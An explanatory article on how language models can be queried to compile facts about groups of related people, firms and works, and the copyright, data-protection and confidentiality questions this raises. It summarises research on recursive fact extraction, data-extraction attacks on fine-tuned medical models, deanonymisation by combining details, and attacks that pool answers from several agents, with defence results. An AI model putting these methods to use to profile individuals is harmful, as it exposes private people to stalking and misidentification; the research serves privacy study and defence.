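# Copyright and privacy risks when AI models can reconstruct facts about groups of related entities

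## What does it mean to reconstruct facts about related entities from a model?

Reconstructing facts about related entities means combining a large language model's separate answers into a collection, such as a staff directory, a family tree, the cast list of a novel or an outline of a company's plans. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the web, which enables them to answer questions about people, firms, places and books. Users mostly ask about one thing at a time, but they can also ask about forty things in a row and put the answers together. The resulting collection can raise questions in copyright, data protection and confidentiality law that the single answers do not.

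Suppose an invented company, Halden Instruments, makes measuring devices and has 40 employees. A user asks a model three separate questions, about Halden's staff changes, the careers of the staff involved and the company's premises. The first answer lists, by name, eight engineers who moved to Leeds in the spring. The second includes the fact that all eight once worked on glucose sensors, which measure sugar in the blood. The third includes the fact that Halden leased clean-room space in Leeds, where firms can make delicate components in almost dust-free air. Each fact had appeared somewhere in public, on a professional profile, in a conference programme or in a property notice, but Halden has announced nothing. No answer mentions a new product. Anyone who reads the three together will guess that Halden is about to make a glucose sensor in Leeds, and will also have a short profile of each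 engineer, with their name, employer, new city and past work.

### Entities and triples

An entity is anything that facts can be about, such as a person, an organisation, a place, a work or a fictional character. Halden, Leeds and each of the engineers are entities. Entities are related when they share a link. For example, the engineers are linked by their employer, and the characters of a novel are linked by the book.

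Computer scientists commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Vienna, capital of, Austria) or (Halden Instruments, leased, clean-room space). *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a theoretical study, assumes that triples can represent all factual knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from Wikipedia pages and drops the triple format, because a sentence there may express several relations at once. A triple also has no place for the date in a phrase like "moved to Leeds in the spring".

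Triples make it easy to see whether a model connects one fact with another. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models store, describes a test for this. A model links one detail about a person, *a*₁, to other details, *a*₂ to *a*ₙ, if *p*(*a*₁ | *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ) > *p*(*a*₁), that is, if it gives *a*₁ a higher probability when the prompt contains the others. An address with no name attached may harm nobody, but it becomes a privacy problem if putting the resident's name in the prompt makes the address likely. The test extends to groups, and Hartmann and colleagues mention linking a football player to her teammates. For Halden, one would check whether the names of seven relocated engineers make the eighth name more probable.

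### How a model holds what it learned

A model consists largely of weights, numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a network influence one another. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes how the weights produce an answer. Software splits the user's question into tokens, words or parts of words, and passes them through the layers of the network. The network then predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with fairy tales in its training data will most likely continue "once upon a" with "time", because training has adjusted the weights to fit such patterns. Similarly, a model that has learned of Halden's lease holds that information in its weights rather than in a lease file. The weights have shifted so that words about clean rooms and Leeds are more likely to follow words about Halden and its premises.

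Attempts to locate a fact within a model have mostly found it in several places. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) had two models complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers, they replaced the model's processing of Merkel's name with its processing of Bill Gates's. They searched for a set of layers where keeping the processing of "Merkel" preserved the answer "German", and where every layer in the set was needed to do so. For most facts, the set contained several layers with gaps between them, and at least one other set led to the same answer.

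Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found single neurons in the early layers of the model Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one entity under its usual name, its misspellings, its acronyms and its names in other languages. When the researchers reversed the signal of the Obama neuron, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. They found this selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities they tested. All 200 were popular, and the effect was weaker in the six other models, so a firm of 40 people may have no neuron of its own. Where the effect does occur, a single name gives access to many facts at once, which helps anyone compiling a profile.

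Whether a model can reconstruct a fact also depends on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different weights under different tasks. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can complete the statement in a context similar to the original. It knows the fact only if it can also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. Even the strongest models fail to recall a good part of what they encode. Similarly, a model may answer only one of "Where did this engineer move?" and "Who moved to Leeds?", so a user who gets nothing from one question can try the other.

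### Answering from the weights and answering from documents

Many products supplement the information in a model's weights with retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. In an example from *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a research tool in ChatGPT was asked about a particular person and found the name of that person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites often use such details as security questions. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) notes that most earlier work measured the personal information in a model's weights, but models with search tools can now collect personal details scattered across many platforms by themselves.

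The Halden answers could come from retrieval or from the model's weights. If the system retrieves the property notice, the notice must be online when the user asks, so taking the page down usually prevents the answer. If the answer comes from the weights, the model can still give it after the page is gone. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a private cryptographic key that a programmer publishes by accident and quickly deletes, but that may remain in a model indefinitely. An answer from the weights also comes with no document for the user to check it against, and it can be out of date.

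A model can often draw on both its weights and the context it is given. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with statements that contradicted what they had learned about world capitals, and extended the test to other kinds of fact. Rephrasing the question shifted a model's reliance on its weights by up to 80 percentage points. A user who sees only the finished answer may be unable to tell which source produced it.

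### Copied text and recalled facts

Much of the legal argument about models concerns copied text, and Cooper and Grimmelmann defined memorisation, regurgitation and extraction for that argument. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can, by any means, get an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction occurs when the user set out to obtain the copy and succeeded. A model memorises during training, so it can contain text that no prompt has yet brought out. Whether such a model is itself a copy in law is a separate dispute. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) recounts that this dispute arose when developers trained commercial systems on copyrighted works.

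Given only the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", an image generator returned a grainy but unmistakable version of a photograph from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann count that as memorisation. Another generator drew Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. They do not count that image as memorisation because, although Vader is recognisable, no such picture existed for the model to copy.

Factual recall resembles the Telford picture because the model can state a fact from its training data without copying any sentence. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, trained models on documents about made-up events, so the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere, and measured word-for-word copying and correct answers separately. Models often learned a fact without copying any document that contained it. Bare lists of facts improved the answers least, and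 varied documents improved them more. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports a larger effect of variety, using biographies of invented people. Models that had seen each biography in five wordings, with the sentences shuffled, later answered questions about the facts correctly over 96.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for models that had seen a single wording. Artificial biographies are tidier than the web, but the result suggests that a model is more likely to recall the engineers' moves, if several profiles and newsletters mention them, than a lease that appeared in one notice.

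Privacy researchers also use "extraction" for deliberately drawing recalled facts out of a model, and in that wider sense the three Halden questions are extraction. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "reconstruction" to mean recovering a near-exact copy of a training text. But someone who reconstructs facts about Halden recovers no text, and a court or researcher would have no original to compare with the finished profile.

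### Why exact-text definitions miss the Halden case

Tests for memorisation usually look for long matches. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and criticises another research team for counting runs of five words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can appear in a model's output by chance, or because the prompt gave it away. The objection is sound for claims about copied books, but facts about companies can be much shorter. "Halden Instruments leased clean-room space in Leeds" has seven words, so a model could repeat the property notice exactly and still fall far below the minimum. Lowering the minimum would let in the coincidental matches that worry Cooper.

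Tests for verbatim copying miss paraphrase, whatever length of match they require. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a training sentence that contains John Smith's phone number and a model that later writes a story in which someone calls John Smith and enters the same digits. The model has revealed the number in new wording. The paper reports a definition designed for such cases. Let *M* be the set of entities in one training text, and let *N* be the smaller set of them that appears in the prompt. The model shows entity-level memorisation if its answer contains any of the rest, *M* − *N*. Suppose a training text is an engineer's profile page that contains her name, "Halden" and "Leeds". If a user supplies her name and "Halden" and the model answers "Leeds", that counts as entity-level memorisation.

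The definition would count all eight moves this way but still miss the glucose sensor, because it applies to one training text at a time and no single text contained the engineers, their earlier work and the clean room together.

### Aggregation and inference

The last step is to combine the answers. Aggregation means collecting separate pieces of information that are each available alone. Inference means deriving a fact that is not in any of the pieces. The table of eight engineers with their moves and past projects is aggregation, because every cell came from an answer. The conclusion that Halden is developing a glucose sensor is inference, and it may be wrong, since the firm could want the clean room for something else.

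Either the user or the model can infer a fact from other facts. Hartmann and colleagues describe training documents which state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. A capable model can then answer that A studies at X, though no document contains that statement. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact, inferred it or guessed correctly. For that reason, Calderon and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning when they tested whether the models had encoded a fact.

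Researchers have given these combinations little attention. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, published between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each addressed. Leaks of training data were the subject of 48.4% of the papers, inference of personal attributes 5.8%, and aggregation 0.2%, or about three papers. They sorted the papers with a language model that agreed with human labels on 96% of a small sample, so the 0.2% figure is rough, but the imbalance is far too large to be a classification error.

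### Three interests, three kinds of law

Authors and publishers can hold copyright in how a text expresses facts, but not in the facts themselves, so a reporter who wrote about the lease has no claim over the fact that Halden signed one. This distinction is harder to apply to fiction, because an author made up every "fact" about a character. Hartmann and colleagues note that fan fiction and borrowed characters have infringed copyright without word-for-word copying, so a novel's cast list is closer to being protected by copyright than a company's staff list is.

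The eight engineers have an interest in controlling their personal data. Under data protection law, especially in the European Union, protection depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person, regardless of how it is worded. The engineers do not lose all protection by having once put their new city on a public profile.

Halden has an interest in confidentiality. Trade-secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lease no longer qualifies once the notice is public. The product plan may qualify, but Halden's own staff and its landlord published the pieces from which a stranger can work it out.

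## How much about related entities can be drawn from a model's weights?

Researchers extracted roughly 100 million facts from the weights of GPT-4.1, a commercial model, for about $14,000. About three quarters of the facts they sampled were true. They used names from each answer for the next questions, so the extraction spread along the links between entities. The method works much better for famous people and organisations than for a firm like Halden, and better for describing one entity than for listing the members of a group.

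### Recursive extraction, step by step

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB, a database of triples, entirely from GPT-4o-mini's answers. They started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and asked the model for everything it could state about him as triples. The prompt told the model to return many triples for popular subjects and few for obscure ones, because without that guidance it returned similar numbers for both.

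The same model then sorted the objects of the triples into named entities and everything else, such as dates and descriptions. A triple giving Bush's affiliation as MIT produced a new entity, MIT, but a triple giving a birth date produced none. In early attempts without a good filter, the extraction kept expanding into translations and vocabulary. Software put each new name in a queue and asked the model the same question about it. Starting from Bush, the extraction reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

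The last step was to merge duplicates. The model had written the same relation in several ways, such as "instanceOf" and "isA", so Hu and colleagues replaced rare relation names with common ones that had similar meanings. People also appeared more than once, for example as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy". Comparing every pair of people would have taken too long, so the software compared only people with the same birth date and merged two entries if their names were close in meaning and 30% of their triples were identical. This method misses a duplicate whenever the model gives one person two birth dates. It also covered only people, and the finished database still had five entries for the river Elbe, three with a length of 1,094 km and two with 1,091 km.

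The process took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. The software queried the model on 5.8 million names, and the model returned facts for half of them, 101 million triples in all.

### The GPT-4.1 run

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in summer 2025. They started from the same seed and stopped ten steps from it. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 in OpenAI fees, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The model classed 1,077,803 of these entities as persons, 118,993 as companies, 111,414 as books and 90,499 as fictional characters.

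The fees averaged about $0.0023 per entity, and each entity yielded an average of 16 triples. At that rate, asking about all 40 employees of Halden would cost nine cents. Earlier estimates, which Hu and colleagues cite, put the cost of a single triple at $2 to $6 in hand-built databases and $0.01 to $0.15 in automated ones. Cost no longer protects anyone from having a profile compiled, though the profile may be wrong or empty.

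Only 43% of the subjects had an entry in Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers. Some of the rest are real entities that Wikidata lacks, and some do not exist. Hu and colleagues checked a sample of subjects against the web and verified 85.3%, judged 3.4% plausible and could not verify 11.3%. An unverifiable subject may be invented or may just have no web presence. In the earlier GPT-4o-mini run, people passed more often than fictional characters, for which the model tended to make up numbered names such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

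The procedure no longer requires a research group. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents an open-source tool that runs it on any topic and in any language, with any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The user can cap the spending and the number of entities. The tool produces a database and a set of linked web pages, one per entity, which is close to a finished product for someone compiling a directory.

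### Whether a run ends, and whether it repeats

The researchers stopped both large runs before they ended by themselves, so 100 million triples is a poor measure of how much the model holds. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested smaller runs by telling the model to stay within one topic, either ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* or the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, and all 30 runs ended when the queue was empty. The television series produced an average of 163 entities and 1,137 triples in two and a half hours, the DAX 40 produced 274 entities, and Babylon produced about 1,670. OpenAI's fees for the entire study came to about $80.

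Results were less clean for other models and languages. The Babylon runs in Italian, German and French had not finished after 96 hours because the model kept listing slight variants of earlier names, such as "Elam's government" and "Elam's government during the Babylonian period". By then, Llama 4 Scout had listed 440,000 entities, most of them invented or off topic, including Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947. A very long list about a small group is therefore a warning that many entries may be false or irrelevant.

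Giordano and Razniewski measured repetition between two runs as the share of all names from either run that appeared in both. The share was 33% for Babylon, 41% for the television series and 51% for the DAX 40. For two lists of equal length, 33% means that about half of each list recurs in the other. Some of the mismatch is only wording, since "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as different names. When they also accepted names with nearly the same meaning, 58% of the Babylon entities had a match. Popular entities recurred more often, with a share of 51% for the most popular quarter of the Babylon entities and 22% for those without a Wikidata entry. One obscure entity, the Celestial Bull, received the same seven triples in the first and fifth runs and none in the other eight.

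Repeating a run therefore helps separate stable answers from those that vary between runs. Giordano and Razniewski kept only the triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs for their final databases, but they did not check whether those triples were correct. Stable answers can still be wrong. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and a Llama model both gave a birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that conflicts with Wikipedia.

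### How errors compound

Hu and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,000 GPT-4.1 triples by having software compare each with web search results. The software classified 75.5% as true, 5.0% as plausible and 19.5% as false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were true, 14% were false and the rest were undecided, mostly because parts of them made no sense. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same database and concluded that GPT-4.1's accuracy is significantly lower than earlier benchmarks had indicated. This is probably because benchmark authors choose questions with known answers, which tend to concern well-known things, whereas recursive extraction also reaches obscure ones.

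When about three in four facts are correct, a profile that combines several of them will probably contain an error. If a user asks for an engineer's employer, city, job title, university and last project, and each answer is right with probability 0.755, independently of the others, the probability that all five are right is 0.755⁵ ≈ 0.245, or about 25%. For the average entity in the database, which has 16 triples, the probability that all are right is 0.755¹⁶ ≈ 0.011, or about 1%, although about 12 of the 16 would still be true. Such a profile would typically be mostly right, but nothing would mark the errors. In a directory that gives one fact about each of Halden's 40 employees, about ten entries would be wrong.

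Treating the facts as independent is a simplification, and probably a poor one. A model that confuses two people with the same name gets many facts wrong at once, and a model trained on hundreds of articles about a person gets most facts about that person right. Suppose that facts about half of all subjects are right 95% of the time and facts about the other half 56% of the time. The average is still 75.5%, but all five facts are now right for 77% of the first group and 6% of the second, or 41% overall. The user sees an equally confident-sounding list in both cases. A reader who already knows something about the subject can guess which group it belongs to, but a recruiter or stalker looking up a stranger often cannot. False details about a named person also create separate duties under data protection law.

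More capable models make fewer mistakes. On sets of about 20,000 entities, Hu and colleagues found web support for 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's. They doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, because they expect the errors to shift to even less-known entities. If they are right, the staff of a small firm will be among the last to have accurate profiles in a model's weights.

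A false entry is also harmless to a user who treats the output as a list of leads and checks each one on the web, which is quick for a lease or a job title. Compounding errors matter most when nobody checks the output or when a fact has no public source.

### Why listing a group is harder than describing a member

If A is B's spouse, B is A's spouse, so a consistent database would contain a triple for each direction. Hu and colleagues counted 318,000 spouse triples in the GPT-4o-mini database, and only 8,000 of them, or 2.5%, had a counterpart in the other direction. The share was somewhat higher for companies, where 6,000 of the 61,000 triples naming a parent company had a matching triple that named the subsidiary. Most spouse triples in the GPT-4.1 database also lack a counterpart.

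These counts make the model look weaker than it is, because the extraction prompts request facts in general and not B's spouse specifically. B may also be too obscure for the model to return anything, or may not exist. In one sample entry, the model had made up the spouse. Direct questions give a fairer measure. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when the question followed the direction of the source text and 74% when it reversed that direction.

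Models are worse at recalling a fact in reverse because they are trained to predict the next word. A profile page that gives an engineer's name and then "works at Halden" teaches the model to go from the name to Halden, but not from Halden to the name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this explanation in controlled experiments. The models had learned that relations have inverses, but failed because of the order of the training text. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

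Researchers disagree on whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each direction. Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models multiple-choice questions. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. They conclude that the models have the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce this failure by hiding words for the model to fill in. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the source entity itself during training, and the evidence is consistent with separate entries for the two directions. Multiple-choice tests cannot settle the disagreement, because a model that sees four candidate names can recall the forward fact for each and pick the name that leads to Halden.

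Either view has the same practical result for anyone trying to list a group. "Where does this engineer work?" follows the order of most profile pages, while "Who works at Halden?" reverses it and is harder for a model to answer. Recursive extraction depends on the harder question, because it adds a person to the queue only when an answer about something else names them. Giordano and Razniewski examined why some entities appeared in one Babylon run but not another, and found that the second run had usually never reached the entity that led to them. Likewise, the directory omits an engineer who appears in no answer about Halden, Leeds or glucose sensors, even if the model could describe the engineer on request.

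A user can get round the model's difficulty in listing a group's members by supplying the names. For example, a user with a conference programme can ask about each speaker's employer and keep those who turn out to work at Halden. The model also has less difficulty with groups whose members the web already lists under the group's name, such as film casts and football squads. In the GPT-4o-mini database, the most common relation for films was "character", with 399,000 triples for about 66,000 films. A novel's characters are therefore much easier to extract than a small firm's staff, which has consequences for copyright as well as privacy.

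### Famous and little-known people

*Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the entity-level definition of memorisation in the previous section. It tested the definition on the emails of about 150 users at Enron, the American energy company, which were in the training data of the GPT-Neo models. Each prompt gave all but one of an email's date, sender, recipient and content, and the model had to supply the missing one. Adding a "soft prompt", a short string of numbers tuned to draw out the answer, produced the best average success rate, 9.04%, in a model with 6 billion weights. This was about three times the rate with ordinary wording. Two models of similar size that had not trained on the emails, as far as their developers disclosed, reached at most 0.4%, so the answers came from memory rather than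 guessing.

These models are small and old by current standards, but one result helps explain later ones. When a combination of entities appeared more than 50 times in the emails, the average success rate exceeded 10%, and above 200 appearances it reached up to 61.2%. Fame has a similar effect because the web repeats facts about famous people in many places.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, measured the effect of fame with a dataset called WikiMem. It covers 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one, judged by page views, article length and the number of languages with an article. For each person, Staufer wrote sentences stating their occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, in eleven wordings. Each wording also had up to 100 versions with a false value. Fifteen models, with between 410 million and 70 billion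 weights, scored the sentences.

The score corrects for what a name alone suggests. Let NLL(*h*, *v*) be the negative log-likelihood of a sentence that links the name *h* to the value *v*, a number that is higher when the model finds the sentence less probable. Let *h̃* stand for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. With the settings Staufer used, the formula simplifies to

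*s*(*h*, *v*) = average of NLL(*h̃*, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*).

A high score means that the model assigns the value a higher probability for this name than for similar-looking names. The model passes a wording if the true value outscores all the false ones. Under Staufer's strict count, a model has memorised a fact only if it passes every wording. By that count, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. If one successful wording is enough, the figure for the well-known people rises above 80%. A real user's success rate falls somewhere between the two counts, because the user can try eleven wordings but cannot tell which answer to believe when they differ.

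Even the lesser-known people in this test have a Wikidata entry, which most people lack. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested ordinary people as well. They first compared eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, and the models answered much more consistently for the famous people. For the invented names, the models often fell back on defaults, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Then 303 residents of 19 EU countries entered their own names in a web tool, chose three facts each from a list of 50, and judged GPT-4o's guesses. Overall, 45% of the first guesses were correct, though accuracy varied widely between facts.

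| Fact | People who tested it | First guess correct | Already online, according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% | 57% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The facts at the top are ones a stranger could often guess from a name. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, and the others reported 28.4%. The facts found in a staff directory are near the bottom, even though most participants who tested their occupation said it was online. But for famous people, at least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave were correct. The chance of guessing a complete birth date is below one in 35,000, so the models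 must have learned those dates.

The tool's design biases the accuracy results in both directions. It asked GPT-4o to complete sentences from the first two letters of an answer, using the true answer's first letters among 20 random fragments. For a participant with blue eyes, it gave the model "bl", a hint that a stranger would not supply. Staufer and Morehouse take the high accuracy for blue eyes as a sign that the model does more than guess the most common colour, but the hint may account for part of it. The tool also often cut answers of several words down to one, which lowers the measured accuracy for employers and universities. The samples for employer and phone number are very small, so their percentages are only rough.

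*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that names also cause problems because many people share them. A model's answer about an ordinary person may describe a better-known namesake. Adding a detail such as "from Stuttgart" narrows down who is meant, but can also steer the model towards stereotypes about people from there.

The name study suggests that GPT-4o, given only the name of one of Halden's engineers, would get gender and native language mostly right but would usually miss the job. Staufer and Morehouse expect a model to produce more when the prompt contains more about the person, though added facts lowered the scores in the WikiMem test. Neither study tested prompts that name a group of colleagues together, which is the case that matters most for a directory.

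### Private records in the training data

Having little web presence stops being a protection if a developer trains a model on private records. Models already reproduce some contact details from ordinary web data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) prompted Pythia-6.9b with the text that preceded 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training documents. The model completed 13.6% of them exactly. That test requires the original wording, as does extracting whole passages from books, and outsiders seldom have the original wording of a private file.

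In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker much less to work with. They fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) to summarise conversations between doctors and patients. Their attacker knows a few medical terms from a patient's record, in no particular order, and wants to know whether the record also contains another term. For example, someone who has read on social media that a patient has high blood pressure might want to learn whether the patient also has osteoporosis. The attacker puts the known terms in a prompt and measures *p*, the probability that the model assigns to the new term. The attacker then gives the same prompt to a second model, fine-tuned on similar notes that don't include this patient's, and measures the new term's probability there, *p′*. A high ratio *p*/*p′* suggests that the term comes from the patient's record.

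Rosenblatt and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 2% of absent terms. It then caught 9.5% of present terms for Qwen 2 7B, 5.3% for Llama 3 8B and 2.9% for Mistral 7B, where a random guess would catch 2%. Rare terms leaked most, and the attack on Llama caught 17.5% of the terms that occurred only once in the training notes. A similar test on criminal case summaries gave weaker results, often catching about twice as many terms as it wrongly flagged. Models trained on the notes many times leaked more than models trained on them once.

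How much an attacker gains depends on the list of candidates. With the Qwen figures, an attacker who tries 1,000 medical terms, ten of which are in the record, would flag about one true term and 20 false ones. With a list of 100 plausible terms, half of them true, the attacker would flag about five true terms and one false one. An insurer that tests thousands of customers for a few likely conditions is closer to the second case. Rosenblatt and colleagues similarly argue that a low success rate still matters at scale.

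It is less certain that the attack links a term to a particular patient, because the false candidates came from notes outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may make a term that occurs once in those data more probable whichever patient the prompt describes. In another test, on a lightly trained Llama model, Rosenblatt and colleagues replaced 75% of the attacker's known terms with wrong ones. The score for one version of the attack fell only from 0.68 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They interpret this as robustness to an attacker's mistakes, but it could equally mean that the known terms contribute little and the attack mainly detects which conditions occur somewhere in the clinic's notes. Testing with false candidates from other patients in the same training data would distinguish the two explanations.

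## How do harmless answers combine into a sensitive one?

Harmless answers become sensitive when a shared detail links them into one record, or when each answer narrows the set of people being described until only one is left. People did both long before language models, by hand or with purpose-built software. Models can now automate most of this work, in some tests for a few dollars per person. During training, they can also combine facts that no single document brought together.

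### Joining records with a linking key

A linking key is a detail found in two sources that lets someone join their contents. In an example from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), the key is a customer number. One system holds the name that goes with each number, and another holds the products bought under it. Together they show that John bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. Insurance records show that he has no diagnosed heart condition. Someone who has seen all three sources can conclude that John suspects a heart problem, which he may not have told anyone.

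That conclusion could be wrong, because John may have bought both products for his mother. The joins are reliable as long as each number belongs to one person. Names are less reliable keys, because two people called John Smith would end up in the same profile. Employer, job title and city together can also serve as a key, and in a firm as small as Halden they will often identify one person. If a conference programme links an engineer's name to a project and a professional profile links the same name to Leeds, the name connects the project to Leeds. Every further source that contains the key adds its other facts about her.

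### Narrowing a group to one person

Someone without a key can still reach one person by narrowing, that is, by combining details that each fit many people. Suppose a town has 200,000 adults, of whom 1 in 50 is a nurse, 1 in 100 speaks Portuguese and 1 in 200 owns a greyhound. An anonymous post on a local forum reveals that its writer is all three. The town has 4,000 nurses, about 40 of them speak Portuguese, and the expected number who also own a greyhound is

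200,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 0.2.

With fewer than one expected match, the combination would usually fit nobody. It does fit the person who wrote the post, and the expected number of other people it fits is also about 0.2. The probability that it fits nobody else is therefore about e^(−0.2), or 82%. A neighbour who knows a Portuguese-speaking nurse with a greyhound can be fairly sure who wrote the post, even though each of the three details fits at least 1,000 people.

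Multiplying assumes that the details are independent, so that nurses are as likely as anyone else to speak Portuguese and Portuguese-speaking nurses are as likely as anyone else to own a greyhound. If the local hospital has recruited in Portugal and 1 in 5 nurses speaks the language, the expected number of other matches rises from 0.2 to 4, and the probability that the writer is the only match falls from 82% to about 2%. If night shifts discourage nurses from keeping dogs, the combination is instead rarer than the calculation suggests. The result is also unreliable if the writer lives outside the town or has changed a detail.

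Facts about related entities are often strongly correlated. All eight Halden engineers who moved to Leeds had worked on glucose sensors. If an anonymous poster is one of them, learning that the poster worked on glucose sensors doesn't narrow the group.

Counts of real records avoid the assumption. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Naming a person who has been singled out requires another source that contains the same details beside the name.

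### Answers from several AI agents

Some organisations divide work among agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as querying a database. One agent might answer staff questions while another handles travel expenses. Even if each agent follows a sensible rule about its own data, someone who questions them all could combine their answers to work out something sensitive.

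A single reply can reveal sensitive information. The benchmark *InferPriv* (2026) tests assistants that remember personal details about their users. An assistant may adapt a reply to a remembered condition that the user never chose to share, and a second model then tries to guess the condition from the reply alone. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes such cases from compositional leakage, in which sensitive information is revealed only when two or more responses are combined.

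Patil and colleagues measured compositional leakage in 119 scenarios. In each, several agents held one table apiece, and no table contained the private fact. In one scenario, the attacker already had the employee numbers for flights to Honolulu. It asked one agent how those employees had paid, another for their names and departments, and a third whether a manager had approved the trips. From the three answers, the attacker could infer that Jane Smith in marketing had flown on a company voucher with Manager B's approval. The test also included legitimate questions that required combining answers in the same way, so a defence that refused everything would score badly.

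The measure, leakage accuracy, is 1 if a language model judges that the questioner's final answer, *ŝ*, matches the target fact, *s*\*, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted a private fact as blocked if the score was 0, and a legitimate question as answered if it was 1.

The researchers gave the attacker, a model called Qwen3-32B, a correct plan of which information to get and in what order, so it did not have to work out whom to ask. They did this to estimate leakage to a questioner who plans perfectly. An outsider who doesn't know which agent holds which information would do worse, though an employee might know. The plan may also have limited the attacker in some cases, since a person who was refused could try another route.

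In the weakest defence, each agent reasoned step by step about its own data without seeing earlier questions. In the theory-of-mind defence, named after the human ability to work out what others know and want, the agent saw the attacker's earlier questions and estimated what the attacker had learned and wanted to find out. In the consensus defence, the agents pooled their records of the attacker's questions and voted, and a single vote to block was enough. The researchers tried each defence with three models from 2025.

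| Defence | Model | Private facts blocked | Legitimate questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Plain reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Plain reasoning | GPT-5 | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | Qwen3-32B | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Theory of mind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Theory of mind | GPT-5 | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Consensus | Qwen3-32B | 86.5% | 70.2% |
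| Consensus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| Consensus | GPT-5 | 88.0% | 66.3% |

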